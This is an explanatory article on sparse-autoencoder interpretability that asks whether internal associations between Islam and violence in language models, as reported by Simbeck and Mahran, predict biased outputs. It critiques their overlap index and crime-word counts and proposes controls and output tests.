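# Whether a language model's internal associations between a group and crime show up in what it writes

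## What a feature is, and four things an association with crime can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate values, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability study to work out how the model arrives at its output. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, found that in five models, short sentences about Islam shared more internal components with sentences about terrorism than short sentences about four other religions did. An *internal association* is a measured link like this one between a group and a concept in a model's internal values. *Output bias* is a measured difference in what a model writes or decides when only the group in the prompt changes. A model could have either without the other, so experiments are needed to determine how they are related.

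### From text to the next token

Models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies from model to model: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, who built a browser tool that lets people without programming skills inspect a model. Each token enters the model as a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the vector then passes through a stack of *layers*. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network does further computation at the token's own position. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds something to it:

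$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. The numbers a model computes for a token inside a layer are called *activations*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

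After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each candidate next token a score, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\big),$$

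where $W_U$ is the matrix, $h_L$ the vector after the final layer and LN a rescaling step. Only the last token of the prompt has access to everything before it, so the prediction that matters for writing comes from its vector. The system appends one token to the text and runs the model again for the next.

Researchers can also apply $W_U$ to the vector at a middle layer to see which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there. At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran, a philosophy student used this method on Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The word "steward" ranked high partway through the model, but at the final layer the top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This is only one prompt, and the student was unsure what general conclusion to draw, but it shows a stereotyped candidate that appeared inside the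 model and did not reach the output.

Developers first train a language model only to predict text, using a large body of it. This produces a *base model*, which continues a prompt much as its training text might have. They then train the model to follow requests and avoid harmful answers, which produces an *instruction-tuned model*. The tuned model may keep much of what the base model learned about a religious group and still answer a question about that group quite differently.

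### The sparse autoencoder

Looking for concepts in a model's individual neurons works badly, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is called the *superposition hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than its vector has entries by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, as long as few of the concepts occur at once.

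A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it on activations from a model whose own weights stay fixed. The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, is now history, but it remains the easiest to follow. It encodes an activation vector $h$ into a code $z$, then decodes $z$ into an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

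$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top h + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $D$ is the dictionary, and each of its columns $d_i$ is a *feature*: a direction that is active on some texts and not on others. The number $z_i$ is that feature's activation, meaning how strongly it is present. (Many papers say "latent" instead, because researchers use "feature" for several different ideas.) Training adjusts $D$ and $b$ to make this loss small:

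$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\|h-\hat h\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i |z_i|}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

A toy case with made-up numbers shows the trade-off. Let the residual stream have two entries, and let the dictionary hold three features, $d_1=(1,\,0)$, $d_2=(0,\,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,\,0.8)$, with $b=(-1.2,\,-1.8,\,-0.26)$. For the activation $h=(1.5,\,1.7)$:

- The products $D^\top h$ are 1.5, 1.7 and 2.26. Adding $b$ gives 0.3, −0.1 and 2.0, and ReLU removes the negative number, so $z=(0.3,\,0,\,2)$.
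- Decoding gives $0.3\,d_1+2\,d_3=(1.5,\,1.6)$, which misses the second entry by 0.1.
- With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is $0.01+0.23=0.24$.

The code $(1.5,\,1.7,\,0)$ would reproduce $h$ exactly but have a higher loss, 0.32, because its entries sum to 3.2. The penalty favors describing the vector with one strong feature and one very weak one, even though this introduces a small error.

Later designs select active features differently. Some keep a fixed number of the largest activations and others learn a threshold, but the general objective is the same. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of any particular structure. The loss doesn't require any feature to match a human concept such as "crime".

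SAE dictionaries are huge but incomplete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Failing to find a feature that joins a group to crime is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the connection.

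### Labels, and what Neuronpedia shows

An SAE does not label the directions it produces. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers run the model over a reference corpus and collect the passages on which the feature is most active, its *top-activating texts*. People, not the model, wrote these passages. Usually a second language model reads them and proposes a label. Cunningham and colleagues scored such labels by having a language model predict from each label how active the feature would be on other passages, then correlating the predictions with the true values. The labels for the first five features they listed scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

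Neuronpedia is a public site for browsing features from models whose weights are free to download. One page covers a feature at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The feature's automatic label begins "references to Islamic themes and entities". The page gives the feature's density as 0.356 per cent, based on 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a public corpus. It also lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, among them "Islam", "Islamic" and "mosque". Such lists come from multiplying the feature's direction by the output matrix, so they leave out any effect the feature has through later layers.

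A feature at layer 24 of the same model has three labels on Neuronpedia, from different labelling methods: "references to terrorist activities and attacks", "attacks, shootings, and violence" and "violent attacks". The tokens it promotes are nearly all forms of "attack". If text about mosques activated this feature, a researcher could report a link between Islam and terrorism, or a link between mosques and violent events, including violence against mosques, depending on which label they used.

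According to Neuronpedia's documentation, automatic labelling often fails, and even an accurate label may describe only the input that activates a feature. For example, a feature listed under "references to terrorism and related concepts" mainly promotes unrelated tokens such as "pymysql". Sharkey and colleagues describe explanations based on the texts that most strongly activate a feature as correlational. Templeton and colleagues add that a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function.

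### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a passage mentions a crime, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give the basic formula for editing features. It changes the code from $z$ to $z'$ and leaves alone whatever part of $h$ the SAE failed to reconstruct:

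$$h' = h + D(z'-z)$$

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations. To steer one feature to a value $c$, the researcher computes $h' = h + (c-z_i)\,d_i$. *Ablation* sets the feature to zero, which reduces the formula to $h' = h - z_i d_i$. In the toy case, steering feature 3 from 2 to 5 turns $(1.5,\,1.7)$ into $(3.3,\,4.1)$, and ablating it instead gives $(0.3,\,0.1)$. The remaining layers then run on the edited vector, and the researcher compares the output with the original.

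Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes and found that the logit of "s" fell the most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to write words like "let's". Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) illustrates steering with a model that drops its standard disclaimer about lacking preferences and answers as a pirate once "pirate" features are activated. Templeton and colleagues typically had to push features beyond any value they had seen on ordinary text, so steering can show what a feature does at a strength it never reaches in normal use.

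*Attribution* is a cheaper estimate of the same kind of effect. If $g$ is the gradient of an output score, such as the difference between two logits, with respect to $h$, then the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = z_i\,(g\cdot d_i).$$

If $g=(0.8,\,-0.6)$ in the toy case, feature 3, by far the most active, has an attribution of $2\times(0.48-0.48)=0$, while feature 1, which is barely active, has an attribution of $0.3\times0.8=0.24$. Something similar happens in real models. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

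Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changes the answer through a pathway the unedited model was not using. Conversely, ablating a feature the model does use may change nothing, because another pathway supplies the same information.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model associates Muslims with crime" can be a claim about any of the following:

- *Co-occurrence*: the training text, or the reference corpus, mentions Muslims and crime together.
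- *Shared response*: some feature is active on text about Muslims and on text about crime.
- *Use*: that feature affects the answer when the model produces one.
- *Expression*: the text the model generates links Muslims and crime.

Consider the sentence "A gunman attacked the mosque during Friday prayers."

If the sentence is in the corpus, it is an instance of co-occurrence, because "mosque" is two words from "attacked". A count of nearby words would miss that the Muslims in the sentence are the victims. We also can't infer from co-occurrence what happens inside the model, where one feature might be active on "mosque" and a different one on "attacked", with no overlap between them. The reference corpus may also differ from the text the model learned from. Templeton and colleagues, for example, drew their top-activating texts from public datasets, not from Anthropic's training data.

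Suppose the violent-attack feature is active on the token "mosque" in this sentence. This shared response is unremarkable, because attention has carried information forward from "gunman" and "attacked", as it must if the model is to represent what happened to the building. It would be more informative if the feature were also active on "This is a mosque", a prompt used by Simbeck and Mahran, which mentions no attack. Even then, the feature might stand for places that appear in news reports, or for the prejudice as a topic. Templeton and colleagues list a feature for "references to Muslims and Islam being associated with terrorism and extremism", a description broad enough to fit both an article condemning the association and a rant endorsing it. By the evidence standards of Lamsiyah and colleagues, finding features active together is weak support for any claim about their role in the computation.

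To test whether the model uses the shared feature, we can add the question "Who was in the building?" A good answer is "Muslim worshippers", and the model needs the connection between the mosque and the attack to give it. If ablating the feature spoils that answer, the model was using the feature to understand the sentence. A person reading the news makes the same connection without thinking any worse of Muslims. A feature can even help a model refuse to write the kind of content that activates it. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for instructions to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was one active on texts about drugs, theft, slurs and violence. A feature for anti-Muslim prejudice could similarly help a model decline to write a prejudiced joke.

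Expression is a claim about generated text, but it does not by itself show bias, because a model that accurately summarises the mosque attack has linked a mosque with a crime in writing. Showing output bias requires a comparison. A researcher could give the model the opening "A man left the mosque and", then the same opening with "church", sample many continuations of each, and count how often the man commits a crime. Ablation and steering can help explain a difference in those counts, but they cannot replace the counts. When Templeton and colleagues forced a hatred feature to 20 times its maximum, Sonnet produced racist abuse, and they warned that this did not mean the model would do so in normal operation. A model might also write more crimes for the man leaving the mosque even though no one has found a feature that responds to both Muslims and crime, since the dictionary may not have captured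 it.

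## Measuring a crime association inside a model

Most research on religious bias has prompted models to write about Muslims and other groups and then examined the text. In a September 2025 study, Simbeck and Mahran of HTW Berlin examined the models' internal features instead. They compared five religions in five models with downloadable weights, all small by current standards: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT, and Llama 3.1 8B.

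One study counted the features that prompts about a religion share with prompts about violence. It also took the features that each religion activates, collected the texts that activate them most strongly, and counted how many of those texts contain a crime word. Islam scores highest on both measures in most of the models. But the two measures give very different results for Hinduism, and neither separates the effect of the religion from the effect of the sentence that mentions it.

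### Counting shared features

Simbeck and Mahran chose 12 terms for Judaism and 13 each for Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism. The Islamic terms include "mosque", "halal", "burka" and "Mecca". They also chose 12 terms for violence: terrorist, militant, radical, extremist, attack, bombing, bomb, gun, weapon, terror attack, massacre and shooting. They put each term into a short sentence of the same form, such as "This is a church" or "This is the Quran", because terms on their own had given less stable features. They submitted every sentence to Neuronpedia, without having a model generate any text, and stored the 20 most active features along with the texts that most strongly activate each one.

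The number of features shared by prompts for the same religion serves as a baseline for how consistently the models represent each of the five religions. In Gemma-2-2B, the counts range from 37 for Judaism and Hinduism to 43 for Buddhism, with Islam at 39. These similar counts make it less likely that Islam overlaps more with violence simply because its prompts activate a more scattered set of features.

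For the main comparison, let $F_r$ be the set of all features that any prompt for religion $r$ activated, and $V$ the same set for the violence prompts. The overlap is the number of features in both sets, $n_r = |F_r \cap V|$. The *Violence Association Index* (VAI) divides a religion's overlap by the average for all five religions in the same model:

$$\mathrm{VAI}_r = 100 \times \frac{n_r}{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_s n_s}$$

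In Gemma-2-2B the overlaps average 38.4. Islam's is 45, so its index is $100 \times 45/38.4 = 117$.

| Model | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism | Islam's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 37 | 45 | 37 | 37 | 36 | 117 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 22 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 24 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 24 | 110 |
| GPT-2 Small | 35 | 42 | 35 | 36 | 38 | 113 |
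| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 109 |

Islam has the highest index in all five models, which is the best evidence in the study. The same religion would come first in all five only once in 625 tries if every religion were equally likely to come first and the models were independent, but the models are far from independent. Three belong to one family, and all five received the same Islamic and violence terms, so one unusual term could push Islam up in every model. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama, Islam leads by a single feature.

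The index also measures only relative association, because its five values always average 100. One religion's score can rise only if others fall. In Gemma-2-9B, four religions score 94 because each shares 17 features with violence, while Islam shares 22. If a model linked all five religions equally to violence, each would score 100, whether the links were strong or weak.

### What the sentence frame does to the index

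Simbeck and Mahran argue that a uniform frame spreads its background noise equally over all the categories, so that the noise can be averaged out. That works if we subtract one religion's count from another's, since anything common to both disappears. It doesn't work for a ratio. Suppose $c$ of the shared features come from the frame, and let $u_r$ be the number that remain for religion $r$, with average $\bar u$. Then

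$$\mathrm{VAI}_r = 100 \times \frac{c+u_r}{c+\bar u},$$

and the larger $c$ is, the closer every religion's index gets to 100.

If 30 of the shared features in Gemma-2-2B come from "This is a", removing them leaves 7 for Christianity, 15 for Islam, 7 for Judaism, 7 for Buddhism and 6 for Hinduism. The average is then 8.4, and Islam's index is $100 \times 15/8.4 \approx 179$. The index would be 136 if 20 features came from the phrase and 294 if 35 did, although Islam is eight features ahead of the next religion in every case.

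The size of the index therefore means little until someone measures $c$. The true difference between Islam and the other religions could be proportionally much larger than an index of 117 indicates. We also can't conclude that Gemma-2-9B, with an index of 122, has a stronger association than Llama, with 109, because the frame may contribute different numbers of features in the two models. The lead of eight features is a better summary, and the obvious next step would be to look at them. The paper gives only counts and doesn't identify the features, though the researchers put their code and data online. Some of the eight might have little to do with violence. "Militant", "radical" and "extremist" all describe people with strong convictions, so a feature for ideology could be active on those words and on "Muslim".

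The figure of 30 is a supposition, but $c$ is likely to be large. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the activations at the words "This is a" are the same whether the next word is "mosque" or "bomb". Unless the user selects particular tokens, Neuronpedia ranks features by their highest activation anywhere in the text. A feature that peaks on the opening words can therefore take one of the 20 places for every prompt that begins the same way.

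Johnny Lin, who built Neuronpedia, warned in a post on the site, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (2025), that the marker placed at the start of a text can have activations high enough to drown out other results, and that some features are active so often that they add noise. The post announced filters for both. Simbeck and Mahran do not report using any filter or selecting the religious word.

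In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) describe how language models produce a few enormous values, called *massive activations*, which can dominate what an SAE has to reconstruct. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, 97 per cent of the variance in the activations lies along a single direction, but leaving out the first token of each text reduces this to 3 per cent. In an SAE they trained on that model, 62 features reconstructed the dominant direction and were active almost exclusively at the first token. Features like these could appear in a top-20 list before the model has reached any religious word.

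Delisle and Tan also trained each SAE several times with different random starting values. In the five most affected models, only 47 to 63 per cent of features had a close match in another run. An overlap of 45 features therefore depends partly on which training run produced the dictionary. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match. The older SAE design, with the sparsity penalty described earlier, largely avoided this problem, and a GPT-2 dictionary in the religion study appears to use that design.

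Selecting only the religious word would remove the features that peak earlier in the sentence, but might not remove every effect of the frame. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence or of the whole text, and others respond to its part of speech. The last words of "This is a mosque" and "This is a bomb" are both nouns in the same position, so both may activate such features.

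The study's tables also suggest that many features activate whatever the topic. Simbeck and Mahran report that all the religious prompts together activated 51 unique features in Gemma-2-2B. If that total is right, the 45 features that Islam shares with violence are at least 88 per cent of those the Islamic prompts activated, and the 37 that Christianity shares with violence are at least 73 per cent of those the Christian prompts activated. Most of the strongest features for "baptism", "gospel" and "communion" are much more likely to respond to short sentences beginning with "This is" than to violence.

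### A count that does not add up

The figure of 51 needs some caution, because the corresponding number for Gemma-2-9B cannot be right as Simbeck and Mahran describe it. They report 18 unique features for all religious prompts combined, but an overlap of 22 between Islam and violence. The features shared with violence are a subset of Islam's features, which in turn are a subset of those for all religions:

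$$|F_{\text{Islam}} \cap V| \;\le\; |F_{\text{Islam}}| \;\le\; \Big|\bigcup_r F_r\Big|$$

The reported numbers are inconsistent with this, because 22 is greater than 18. The total is even smaller than the 20 features stored for a single prompt, although the paper reports that some prompts activate fewer than 20.

The two numbers probably count different things. The 18 appears in the part of the table about overlap within religions, so it may include only features that several prompts share. Or the counts may treat layers differently. Neuronpedia numbers features separately in each layer, so feature 10142 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, which it lists under "references to Islamic and Muslim culture and contexts", is unrelated to feature 10142 at another layer. A script that kept only the feature numbers would count the two as one. Running the published code could settle the matter.

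The discrepancy leaves Islam's lead over the other religions in place, because all five overlaps presumably come from the same procedure. But it undermines the paper's conclusion that Gemma-2-9B has the most compact representation of religion, which depends on the figure of 18. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the researchers list three dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, two each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-9B-IT, and one each for Gemma-2-9B and Llama. The two models with one dictionary also have the smallest overlaps with violence, so the differences between models may partly reflect how many dictionaries the researchers searched.

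### Counting crime words in the texts

For the second measure, Simbeck and Mahran searched the top-activating texts of each religion's features for twelve words: terrorism, terrorist, crime, criminal, violence, extremist, extremism, attack, radical, assault, shooting and bomb. Words such as "theft", "fraud" and "murder" are missing, so the list leans towards political violence. The table gives the percentage of texts that contain at least one of the words.

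| Model | Corpus | Christianity | Islam | Judaism | Buddhism | Hinduism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Pile | 1.87 | 2.02 | 1.82 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pile | 2.77 | 2.98 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Pile | 2.44 | 3.46 | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| GPT-2 Small | OpenWebText | 6.43 | 6.88 | 6.74 | 6.72 | 7.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | 2.52 | 3.23 | 2.54 | 3.26 | 4.44 |

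Islam has the largest share of texts with crime words only in the three Gemma models. Hinduism has the largest share in GPT-2 Small and in Llama, where Buddhism is also slightly ahead of Islam. The researchers suggest that the training data may reflect political conflict in particular regions. But that doesn't fully explain Llama's results, because Hinduism also has the smallest overlap with the violence prompts in that model, at 10 features. If both measures captured how closely a model links a religion with violence, they should not rank the same religion first and last in the same model.

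To see what the percentages measure, start again from "This is a mosque". The prompt activates a feature, Neuronpedia returns the passages on which that feature is most active, one passage contains the word "attack", and the passage goes into Islam's total. Several things can go wrong between the prompt and the total:

- The feature may respond to the frame. In that case its texts are the same for every religion, and they pull the five percentages together just as frame features pull the index towards 100.
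- The feature may be only weakly active on the prompt, while the passages show what it responds to at its strongest.
- The crime word may be nowhere near the word that activated the feature, since the excerpts on Neuronpedia are about a paragraph long.
- The word may describe a crime against the group, as in the sentence about the gunman at the mosque, or no crime at all. "Attack" also matches a heart attack, and "radical" a radical reform of the liturgy.

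Reading a sample of the passages and noting who did what to whom would deal with the last of these. A keyword search can't.

The differences are also less certain than they appear from the totals. The Islamic total for Gemma-2-9B is 9,630 texts, or 37 for each of the 260 combinations of a prompt with one of its 20 features. Prompts for the same religion activate many of the same features, so the total almost certainly includes the same passages repeatedly. Even if every text were an independent sample, Islam's lead over the next religion would be about 1.2 standard errors in Gemma-2-2B and 0.9 in Gemma-2-9B, so chance alone could easily produce both leads.

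The lead in Gemma-2-9B-IT is larger, at about 4.6 standard errors. But if the 13 Islamic prompts all contributed the same texts, the effective sample would be 13 times smaller, and the lead would fall to about 1.3 standard errors. The actual amount of repetition is somewhere between none and this. Texts for the same feature also tend to resemble each other. In Gemma-2-9B, Islam's lead over Christianity is only about 20 texts, so a single feature with 37 texts, most of them about attacks, could account for it.

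### The choice of corpus

For all five religions, GPT-2 Small's crime-word percentages are two to four times those of the Gemma models. Simbeck and Mahran list it among the smaller models whose associations are noisier and more exaggerated. But its texts come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, whereas Gemma's come from the Pile, which also contains much computer code and scientific writing. Llama's come from SlimPajama, according to its feature pages on Neuronpedia. If crime words are generally more common in OpenWebText, GPT-2 Small would score higher even if its features responded to religion in the same way.

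The researchers' geographical results raise the same question. They searched the texts for place names and found that Europe and North America came up most often for all five religions, which they read as a sign of a Western focus. The models may have that focus, but one would also expect this result if the corpora mention Europe and North America more than other regions, whatever the topic.

The corpus can even change what a feature seems to be about. In the classic demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, in different collections of text. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they were about characters taking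 a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across their collections. They also picked random directions in BERT's activations and examined the top ten sentences for each. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82 per cent of these sets, about the same rate as for real neurons, compared with 14 per cent for sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a clear theme in the top texts isn't enough to show that the model uses the direction for that theme. Simbeck and Mahran cite this work when they explain why they prefer SAE features to neurons, but their second measure still depends on one corpus per model.

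SAE features have related problems. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examined a Gemma-2-9B dictionary of 131,000 features on 10 million tokens from another web corpus. On average, 15 per cent of the features in a layer were never active, and 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, only about 10 per cent were active fewer than 200 times. The choice of corpus may therefore matter more for large dictionaries, such as the 131,072-feature dictionary that Simbeck and Mahran used for Gemma-2-9B-IT.

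van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable the scores for automatic labels are, by ranking features according to how well their labels predicted when they were active. For one common scoring method, the ten best features on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4, another collection of web text, *less* than chance would predict. Drawing new examples from the same corpus could also reshuffle the rankings almost completely. These are scores for labels, so they don't show how much the crime-word percentages would move, but anyone who repeated the count on a second corpus could find out.

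### A model trained on 37 novels

The Pile is not Gemma's training data, so even a perfect search of it would not show which sentences led Gemma to form a feature. In a companion study, *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) approached this problem by training their own model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters, about 7.6 million tokens in all. They trained an SAE on each of the model's eight layers, using text from the same novels.

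In the novels, "wife", "husband" and "daughter" appear in similar contexts. A network can predict the next word better if its activations for these words share a component. The SAE can then use a single feature for that component to reconstruct many tokens. Such a feature can form without anyone labeling the words as "family".

To find out which features had formed, Mahran and Simbeck wrote 665 short prompts and marked each with the concepts it expresses, from a list of eleven: female gender, male gender, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. They compared how often a feature is active with and without a concept:

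$$\Delta P = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept present}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept absent})$$

They kept only features that were active on 5 to 150 prompts and had a positive $\Delta P$ for some concept. This procedure is better than the religion study's because it would exclude a feature that responded to a sentence frame. Such a feature would be active on nearly every prompt, which is above the upper limit, and its $\Delta P$ would be near zero, since the frame is there whether or not the concept is.

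The number of selective features grew from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh. Features that responded to two concepts most often linked gender, family and marriage. By the last layer, marriage was also closely connected with wealth and society, but only weakly with love. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits the period, when people discussed marriage largely in terms of money and social standing. They support the comparison with literary scholarship and examples from the novels.

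But some of the pattern may come from the prompts. The researchers marked "His wife" as an example of marriage, female gender and male gender, so a feature that responded only to the word "wife" would count as a link between marriage and gender. Love had few features of its own, so it had fewer to share with marriage. The researchers say that other concepts might have given different results. They have the complete training text, so they could run a more direct test. They could count how often each pair of concepts appears together in the novels and check whether the most frequent pairs share the most features. They could then remove the passages that join two concepts, retrain the model, and see whether the shared features disappear. Doing this for religion and crime would show whether co-occurrence in the training text causes their overlap.

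### Controls for the overlap

The simplest control for the religion study is to run the frame with neutral words, such as "This is a table", "This is a carpenter" and "This is a festival". The researchers could treat any feature that appears in the top 20 for most of these sentences as background and remove it before counting, which would replace the assumed 30 with a measured number. They should also restrict the search to the religious word and exclude the marker at the start of the text. Finally, they should account for the articles, since "This is the" and "This is a" are different frames, and one religion's terms may take "the" more often.

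The term lists for each religion also need to match. The Islamic list has two garments, "burka" and "hijab", and the Christian list has none. The Christian list has a pope, a priest and a pastor, while the Hindu list has no clergy. "Burka" appears in news reports about bans and policing, so it may activate political features that no term on the Christian list would. A fairer design would give every religion the same kinds of terms, such as one holy book, one building, one garment, one festival and one word for a believer, and would use terms that are about equally common.

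Non-religious comparisons would help show what any remaining overlap means. Embassies and schools also appear in news reports of attacks. If "This is an embassy" shares as many features with the violence prompts as "This is a mosque" does, the features may represent places that make the news. Nationalities and political parties could serve as similar comparisons for the word "Muslim". Another check would be to replace the violence prompts with prompts about medicine or sport. If Islam has the highest overlap with those too, its terms activate more widely shared features, and the result is not specific to violence.

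The crime-word percentages need a base rate, preferably two. One is the percentage for random excerpts from the same corpus, which would show whether 7 per cent is high for OpenWebText. The other is the percentage for all excerpts that mention the religion, whichever features they activate. If 4.4 per cent of all SlimPajama excerpts that mention Hinduism contain a crime word, then Llama's 4.44 per cent only reflects how often crime words appear in such excerpts.

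*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a measure that accounts for base rates, using SAEs trained on two small Pythia models. The measure linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, compared with how common that token is in general, and accepted the link if the ratio was above four. It rejected all 16 meaningless features included as a check, among them random directions and features that were almost never active. The experiments then used fresh text to test the effect of ablating the features with the highest ratios. For 45 per cent of these features, ablation harmed the model's prediction of the linked token clearly more than its prediction of other tokens, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were about equally active. The measure therefore carried real information about what features do, but more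 than half of the features that passed it and were ablated had no demonstrated effect specific to their linked token.

A permutation test would show whether Islam's lead could come from an arbitrary choice of terms. The researchers could shuffle the 64 religious terms into five random groups of the original sizes, recompute the index for each group, and record the highest value, since any of the five religions could have had the highest index. After a few thousand shuffles, they would know how often random groups produce an index of 117 or more. The shuffled groups contain the same frame features as the real ones, so the test works even if no one has removed those features.

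In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) used this kind of test to find features behind the philosophical vocabulary that Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, tends to use when asked what fascinates it. They compared feature activations on those answers with activations on recipes and car-repair instructions. With 32,000 features, some will differ between the two sets by chance, so they shuffled the texts 200 times and recorded the largest difference in each shuffle. They also drew 500 random resamples and counted how often each feature stayed among the top 50. A similar resampling of the religious terms would show whether Islam's lead depends on one or two of them. If the lead disappeared when "burka" was left out, it would be evidence of an association with burkas only.

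### Harm without a biased sentence

Even if Islam's lead survived all these controls, it might not affect what the model writes. Simbeck and Mahran argue that an association inside a model can do harm anyway, through how the model prioritises and structures information. Their example is a recommender system, which could inherit an association between a religion and violence without ever producing a biased sentence.

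The example is plausible because many systems use a language model's activations without having it generate text. A news site might turn each article into a vector and recommend articles whose vectors are most similar to those of articles a reader has already read. If a feature has strength $a$ in one vector and $b$ in another, it adds roughly $ab$ to their dot product, a common measure of similarity. A feature that is strongly active on both articles about Ramadan and articles about bombings would make their vectors more similar, so the site might recommend more stories about terrorism to someone who reads about fasting. The overlap count doesn't measure the size of this effect, because it counts a feature the same whether it is barely active or dominates the vector.

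However, the recommender produces a ranked list, which we can measure. A harmful association would be a form of output bias here, even though the output contains no generated text. Researchers could create pairs of reading histories that differ only in religion, for example recipes for Ramadan and recipes for Lent, and count the stories about violence in the top ten recommendations for each. If the counts differed, they could ablate the features that Islam shares with violence, rebuild the vectors and rank the articles again. As a control, they would also have to ablate equally active features unrelated to either topic, because any large change to the vectors could disturb the ranking. If the gap shrank only when they removed the shared features, the recommender example would have experimental support. If the lists were the same for both readers from the start, the association would have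 done no harm in that system, however high its index.

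## Measuring what a model says about a group, and whether internal scores predict it

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 language models whether the writers of short texts were hireable. Every model slightly favoured writers with typically Black names over writers with typically White ones. But when two versions of a text differed only in dialect, every model preferred standard English to African American English, usually by a much larger margin. The models look biased in opposite directions depending on whether the test signals race by name or by dialect, and no single internal score could predict both results. So before comparing internal scores with output bias, we need to know what each output test measures.

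### Counting continuations

A continuation test gives the model the start of a text, changes only the group, and lets the model write on. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations of "A man left the mosque and" and 1,000 of "A man left the church and". In this invented example, 62 of the mosque continuations mention a crime, against 31 of the church continuations. The gap is 31 per 1,000, and its standard error is

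$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.062\times0.938}{1000}+\frac{0.031\times0.969}{1000}}\approx 0.0094.$$

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, here from about 13 to 49 per 1,000. The interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With only 100 continuations of each opening, 6 mentioning a crime for one and 3 for the other, the interval would run from −27 to 87 per 1,000. This includes zero, so the test could not rule out chance.

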